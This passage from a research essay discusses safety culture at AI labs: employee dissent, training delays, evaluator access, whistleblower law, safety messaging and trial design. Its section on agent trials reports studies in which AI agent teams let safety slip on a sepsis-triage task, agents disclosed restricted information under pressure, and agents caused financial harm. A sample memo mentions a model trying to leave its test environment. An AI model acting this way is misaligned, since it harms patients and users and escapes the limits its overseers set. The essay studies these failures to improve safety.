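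People at Anthropic can evidently say alarming things in public, at least about AI. The company's case for its existence starts from the claim that AI is dangerous, so agreeing with Coxon about the danger didn't contradict the mission. Saying that Anthropic itself should stop would be a harder test of openness. Scientists at Los Alamos similarly argued freely about physics but very little about whether to build the bomb. The comparison is imperfect, because two members of OpenAI's safety staff responded to Coxon by posting, in a personal capacity, that the labs should slow down.

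Money could make employees more or less willing to criticize their company. Coxon gave up his unvested stock by leaving, which makes his objection more credible, but he had less at stake than colleagues who had spent years there. An employee with a lot of stock has more to lose if criticism hurts the company, but once she can sell it, she can also afford to lose her job.

### Fears of release and a delayed training run

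For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer thought the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

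Within a day, a summary of the same article had added the metaphor of a race. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, Wright (2026) wrote that staff suspected their leaders were "too focused on winning the AI race to care". Winning is a different motive from profit, since a company could win the race at a huge loss. A researcher who counted how often staff blame "the race" in press reports would partly be counting journalists' metaphors.

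Some staff seem to blame racing. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) interviewed researchers who thought the leading companies focused too much on racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind. But it is hard to tell from such remarks whether the researchers blamed the competition itself or the way their leaders talk about it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Six days later, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks described earlier and said that no incident had prompted it.

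The delay probably reduced Anthropic's lead only slightly. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Staff pressure may have contributed, although the reply to Mills shows that Anthropic had started delaying training before her article appeared. Competition could also favor a delay for security, because a company whose model is stolen loses its lead. Anthropic had just gone public, and its investors could have favored either choice, since they want growth but would lose a lot of money in a disaster.

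The word "pacing" may have mattered too. Amodei had publicly promised that Anthropic would pace itself, so doing nothing would have embarrassed him in front of staff, reporters and Coxon's very large audience. This could have made his own words harder for him to ignore, which is a different effect from those in the experiments, where a word changed how readers saw a problem.

### Who may share what with whom

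French-Owen called OpenAI very secretive. He couldn't tell people in any detail what he was working on, the company used separate Slack workspaces with different permissions, and it guarded its revenue figures even more closely. Hiding revenue does little to prevent unsafe use of research, which suggests the company was worried at least partly about investors and competitors.

The three fired researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to limit what outside evaluators could see. OpenAI didn't end the work, and about six weeks after the firings it announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope of the work with them, can redact confidential information and can ask them to delay publication. In October Anthropic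 gave six METR staff access like that of its own employees. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

Within the same two months, OpenAI fired people for mishandling sensitive information and opened itself to outside evaluators. These actions are compatible because OpenAI was willing to share information under agreements its managers had signed, but much less willing to let individual employees decide what to share. The theories predicted more secrecy under a race frame, but they didn't distinguish how much an organization shares from who decides what to share.

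Some people at the labs now favor keeping the strongest models for internal use, which would add another kind of secrecy. This would protect the public from misuse of those models but leave fewer outsiders able to notice their faults. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### What whistleblower rules cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some lab employees who report dangers. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish employees responsible for managing serious risks, or use contracts to silence them, if the employees reasonably believe one of two things. One is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and the other is that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic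 risk is roughly one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

A covered employee can take her concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. If an employee sues over retaliation, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

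SB 53 fits the episodes of 2026 poorly. The list of people an employee can tell doesn't include journalists, readers of X or evaluators such as METR. Coxon trained models, so he probably didn't have the kind of job the law covers. The law is most useful to someone who is already fairly sure of a danger, so the test engineer would have a problem too, even if her odd reading came from an AI model. She can't explain the reading, and a doubt that needs nine more days of testing isn't yet a specific and substantial danger.

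Other California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a crime or a breach of regulations, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no rule, which is the gap the 2024 letter pointed out. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect people who report AI dangers as well as violations.

Company policies can protect whistleblowers more than the law does, if employees know the policies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit contracts.

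Legal protection doesn't cover most public criticism, so it probably explains little of the growth in that criticism. It may have led to more internal reports, which outsiders would rarely hear about.

### The people nobody has counted

OpenAI and Anthropic both recruit people who believe in a mission, and their employees often complain in public. That counts against the simple claim that mission talk silences people. But it doesn't show that these labs are unusually open, because employees who stay silent don't appear in these accounts.

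The number of safety objections at a lab doesn't show how willing its employees are to speak up, because nobody knows how many employees at any real lab are worried. A lab with 1,000 employees might have 100 with a serious safety concern, of whom 30 say so. Another lab of the same size might have 20, of whom 15 say so. The first lab would look more open because it produces twice as many objections, even though only 30 percent of its worried employees speak up, compared with 75 percent at the second.

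Growth distorts the count further. If the first lab triples in size and nothing else changes, 90 people will object instead of 30, and a newspaper could report a surge of dissent. Many more people have also become worried as AI has improved and the labs have had serious accidents. The increase in criticism since 2024 could come from greater worry, greater openness or larger staffs.

The largest visible group is the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the pacing petition. If the company still had at least the 3,000 employees French-Owen described, the signers were at most about 13 percent of the staff. The others may have disagreed, been too busy or been afraid to sign, and the signatures don't show which. Signing was fairly safe because OpenAI endorsed the petition.

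No published study appears to have measured safety climate inside a leading AI lab. The labs may survey their own staff, but they haven't released results comparable to those BST collected at NASA, which showed that employees were much more willing to challenge a coworker than to raise a safety concern with a superior. The same could be true at an AI lab without outsiders knowing.

The available evidence on how AI labs handle safety concerns is indirect. Fortune (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", in which two watchdog groups gathered legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts to question the company's safety culture. The collection is useful for finding problems, but it probably overrepresents them, because the groups were looking for problems and satisfied employees rarely document their experience. The Future of Life Institute grades companies mainly on their policies and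 published work, which can look good even when a company's practices are unsafe. OceanGate's safety manual, for example, would have scored quite well.

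## Changing a lab's messages and testing the effect

The findings so far suggest four changes to what a lab tells its staff, some with much better support than others.

The best-supported change is to mention safety and speed together in daily instructions. The evidence includes the factory trial of supervisors' everyday talk and a similar study on building sites. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the building-site study. Researchers gave construction foremen feedback every two weeks on how often they discussed safety with their crews. The foremen discussed it more, the sites became safer, and talk about production did not decline.

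A lab could also say in advance what would justify a delay, so that a test engineer with an odd reading would not have to guess whether nine days is too long. In the NASA experiments, messages about accountability and a project's significance made people examine near misses more critically. Beckel and colleagues describe Brazilian building projects that wrote safety requirements into their weekly and daily plans, after which crews completed more than 80 percent of work packages safely. Neither study tested a rule for postponing a launch, so the support is indirect.

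The evidence for presenting new work as something to learn from is weaker and comes mainly from the 16 heart surgery teams. A lab that copies the successful surgeons' words should also copy the limits they set on early cases.

The fourth change is to report rivals' progress accurately. Biologists who believed they had a competitor planned to finish six months sooner, and players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tended to copy a rival's unsafe moves. So beliefs about rivals affect behavior, but nobody has tested whether correcting an exaggerated belief makes people more careful. If the rival is close, accurate news could make researchers hurry.

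### One memo, rewritten twice

Suppose an AI lab wants to release a model on May 14, and its director drafts this "race memo":

> The race is on. Our rivals are right behind us, and only the first lab to launch will matter. We ship on May 14, no excuses. Move fast, clear every obstacle, and work safely.

A colleague who dislikes race talk turns it into an "exploration memo":

> We are setting out into unknown territory, and nobody knows what we will find. We ship on May 14, no excuses. Press on, clear every obstacle, and work safely.

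This version replaces the metaphor and removes the rivals, but the deadline is just as rigid and safety is still an afterthought. It gives an engineer no guidance on what to do with an odd test result. Changing metaphorical words alone has had almost no effect in experiments, so this version probably wouldn't achieve much.

A "detailed memo" makes all four changes:

> We plan to release the model on May 14. One competitor has announced a similar model for June, and we know of no others due before the fall. This is our first model that can work for a week without supervision, so we expect surprises, and only 200 testers will have it until we understand those surprises. This week, please finish the browsing tests and read every log in which the model tried to leave its test environment. If nobody can explain a result, Priya Nair will postpone the launch until we have repeated the test. She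 doesn't need my approval, and a delay for this reason will not reduce anyone's bonus.

- **The competitor.** "Right behind us" becomes a date that staff can check. The claim that only the first lab matters is gone, because the director had no evidence for it.
- **The surprises.** Staff hear that odd results are likely and worth reporting. The limit of 200 testers keeps "we expect surprises" from becoming a reason to carry on regardless.
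- **The week's work.** "Work safely" becomes a specific task in the same sentence as the urgent one.
- **The delay.** "No excuses" becomes a condition for postponing the launch, with a named person who can apply it.
- **The bonus.** An engineer who reports a problem knows that she won't cost her colleagues money.

The last two changes alter who decides and what people stand to lose, as well as the wording. If staff became more careful after the detailed memo, the director couldn't be sure that her wording was the reason.

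### The FAA's review of safety programs

Beckel and colleagues reviewed studies from 2001 to 2025. Among programs that changed communication, they found clear evidence for training supervisors to talk about safety but only limited evidence for campaigns. One company's campaign included posters, training, team discussions and a video in which the chief executive said that safety always comes first. Injuries fell, but the campaign was part of a larger effort, so the messages may not have caused the drop. In healthcare, lessons about speaking up often failed to change behavior, but video messages of support from senior staff improved it.

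Changes to procedures had mixed results as well. Two industrial plants made it compulsory to report near misses, and only the plant whose leaders were strongly committed improved. At three Swedish building sites, researchers taught staff to hold structured planning meetings. Safety climate got worse there while it improved at comparison sites, possibly because workers saw the meetings as a push for efficiency. (Two of the three sites had also had recent layoffs and management changes.)

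A program that gave workers more authority had the most striking result. At the Union Pacific Railroad, workers observed each other's safety practices, and a committee of workers helped run the program and fix the causes of risky behavior. Risky behavior fell by 80 percent, and derailments and other incidents fell by 81 percent. A similar program at Amtrak failed. It had left managers off the committee, so employees didn't know who was in charge, and it had no measurable goals. The review covers rewards in less detail, mostly as one part of a larger program.

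The review doesn't rank communication against procedures, rewards or authority, and its evidence couldn't support a ranking because the successful programs usually combined several measures, many studies had no control group, and journals are more likely to publish successes. The reviewers found no tested programs for two of the ten parts of the FAA's model of safety culture, a questioning attitude and careful decision-making. An engineer with an unexplained reading needs these two most. Branch and Olson (2011), in *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, had already told the US nuclear regulator that there was no simple recipe.

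### How many people a trial needs

A lab could test the memos by randomly choosing whether each team receives the race memo or the detailed one, then having managers send messages that match their team's memo for six months. To isolate the effect of the messages, it would first have to give everyone the same delay rule and bonus protection. Neither memo should say anything false, because staff will make real safety decisions after reading it.

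The meta-analysis of metaphor described earlier found r = 0.09, which is a cautious guess at the effect. The detailed memo might do more, since it also contains facts. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert r to d: 2 × 0.09 / √(1 − 0.09²) ≈ 0.18.
2. Work out how many people each group needs if the lab assigns them one by one: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.18² ≈ 480. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real.
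3. Allow for teams. Teammates tend to answer alike, so eight of them provide less information than eight strangers. If their answers correlate at 0.10, the multiplier is 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.10 = 1.7.
4. Multiply: 480 × 1.7 ≈ 820 people per group, or about 103 teams.

The correlation of 0.10 is a guess. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care*, the plan for a workplace trial, used 0.037, a figure from Italian public servants. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations are between 0 and 0.20.

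| Correlation between teammates | Multiplier | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.037 | 1.26 | about 600 |
| 0.10 | 1.7 | about 820 |
| 0.20 | 2.4 | about 1,150 |

If the lab planned for 0.10 and the truth was 0.20, its chance of detecting the effect would drop from 80 to about 66 percent. Safety climate is by definition a shared view, so 0.20 is quite possible.

Only a large lab could run this trial on its own. The hypothetical laboratory with 200 staff has 25 teams of eight, so its trial could detect only effects of about d = 0.5 or larger, far larger than any wording is likely to produce. Several small labs could run the trial together. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends measuring the outcome before the trial starts, which makes the comparison more precise. It also recommends adding teams instead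 of enlarging them, and signing people up before anyone knows which group they will be in.

### Leaks and outcomes

Staff will forward the memos to each other, which will make any effect look smaller than it is. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that in trials of mental health treatments, about one in eight people in the comparison group typically received the treatment meant for the other group.

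Assigning whole teams reduces leaks, but it isn't always worth the extra participants. Suppose the lab assigned people individually, and one in eight of those given the race memo behaved as if they had received the detailed one. The measured difference would shrink by an eighth, and the lab would need about 630 people per group, still fewer than the 820 needed when assigning teams. Individual assignment no longer requires fewer people once leaks affect about 23 percent of the group. Leaks among teammates who share an office and a chat channel would probably exceed that, so assigning teams makes sense here. The lab should also ask everyone at the end which memos they saw.

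The trial should measure what people do. In another study in the FAA's review, construction supervisors took a 2.5-hour course in safety leadership and then said they intended to use more safety practices, but nothing measurable changed for their workers. A lab could count:

- near-miss reports
- doubtful tests that teams repeated
- launch delays that staff requested, and how many managers granted
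- concerns that staff took to someone above their own manager
- results that teams withheld from outside evaluators

Near-miss reports are hard to compare if some teams have more near misses than others. The lab could therefore warn everyone that some faults will be artificial, plant the same five faults in every team's test data, and count how many each team reports.

Requests to delay a launch matter most but are rare. If 10 percent of teams with the race memo and 20 percent of teams with the detailed memo asked for a delay, a trial with 103 teams per group would have about an even chance of detecting the difference. The planted faults would therefore be a better main outcome.

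### Trials with AI agents

AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools, now do much of the labs' work, so their instructions are part of a lab's internal messages. A lab can randomly vary those instructions over thousands of runs, and separate runs don't share information.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while costing no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95 percent, at $4,000 each would exceed the $100,000 budget.

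The teams usually gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

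Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients, and fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after accounting for those three behaviors. The researchers didn't assign the behaviors at random, so this doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap. The same behaviors explained little of the gap on the news task.

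The best remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the team's score by 32 points, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the document alone. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviews were about safety. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, a message close to that of NASA's "If it's not safe, say so" posters for engineers. This is a reason to name Priya Nair in the memo instead of declaring that safety is everyone's job.

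The sepsis score counts only missed cases, so a program that treated everyone would get a perfect score even though the hospital could not afford it. The study also compared ways of assigning responsibility, not descriptions of the mission.

*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) comes closer to testing a frame. A coding agent whose instructions expressed trust in it found 25 percent more hidden bugs than one with no such message, while threats of replacement made no reliable difference. The evidence is weak because the author invented the trust-based instructions, which also included a five-step method for finding bugs.

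Pressure can make agents much less safe. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Workerville*, gave six models the same tasks with different messages from a simulated supervisor. When the supervisor was pushy instead of supportive, the share of runs in which agents disclosed restricted information rose by 47 percentage points. But the pushy supervisor sometimes asked for such disclosures outright, so this was partly a test of obedience. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents sacrificed safety to finish urgent tasks when they lacked a resource they needed, even though nobody had asked for anything harmful. Telling an agent "no excuses" when its test is stuck may therefore be a bad idea.

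Results like these may not carry over to people. An agent has no bonus or career to protect. In the teams Srinivasan and colleagues studied, every programmer could already edit the shared files, so a few sentences were enough to create a safety lead. A human safety lead would also need protection from the manager whose launch she postponed.

Agents can also react in ways that theories about people don't explain. Luo and colleagues gave some agents memories full of resentment or careless precedents. Adding a supportive supervisor and cautious coworkers raised those agents' rate of unsafe behavior by 14.5 percentage points.

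Copies of one model also behave more alike than people do. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of the AI race game into eleven patterns of play. Human players produced all eleven, but every game Claude Opus 5 played fit one of two. Running one model many times is therefore a poor substitute for testing many employees.

Results may not even carry over from one model to another. In the simulated economies of *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), pressure from another character raised one model's violation rate from 29.5 to 48.1 percent, while a second model's rate fell from 10.1 to 7.8 percent. A lab should therefore use agent trials to choose instructions for the particular agents it runs, and at most to identify memos worth testing on its staff.

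### Is this only public relations?

A skeptical engineer could fairly object that the exploration memo is public relations if the deadlines, bonuses and promotions stay the same. Beckel and colleagues warn that staff may see even a well-meant safety program as disingenuous, which erodes trust. A lab could also use the memo as a reason not to set up an independent safety authority like the Navy's, even though an authority would probably do more good.

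The detailed memo is harder to dismiss because it contains promises that staff can check. They can see whether the competitor's model comes out in June, whether Nair ever postpones a launch, and whether anyone loses a bonus when she does. Putting the delay rule in writing also makes it harder for the director to break, much as Amodei's promise to pace Anthropic may have been harder for him to break because he made it publicly. If the director would have accepted a nine-day delay all along, telling the engineer so corrects a false impression the race memo may have given her.

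But if a team asks for a delay under the rule and the director overrules Nair, the engineer's objection will have been right, and staff will be less likely to believe the next memo.
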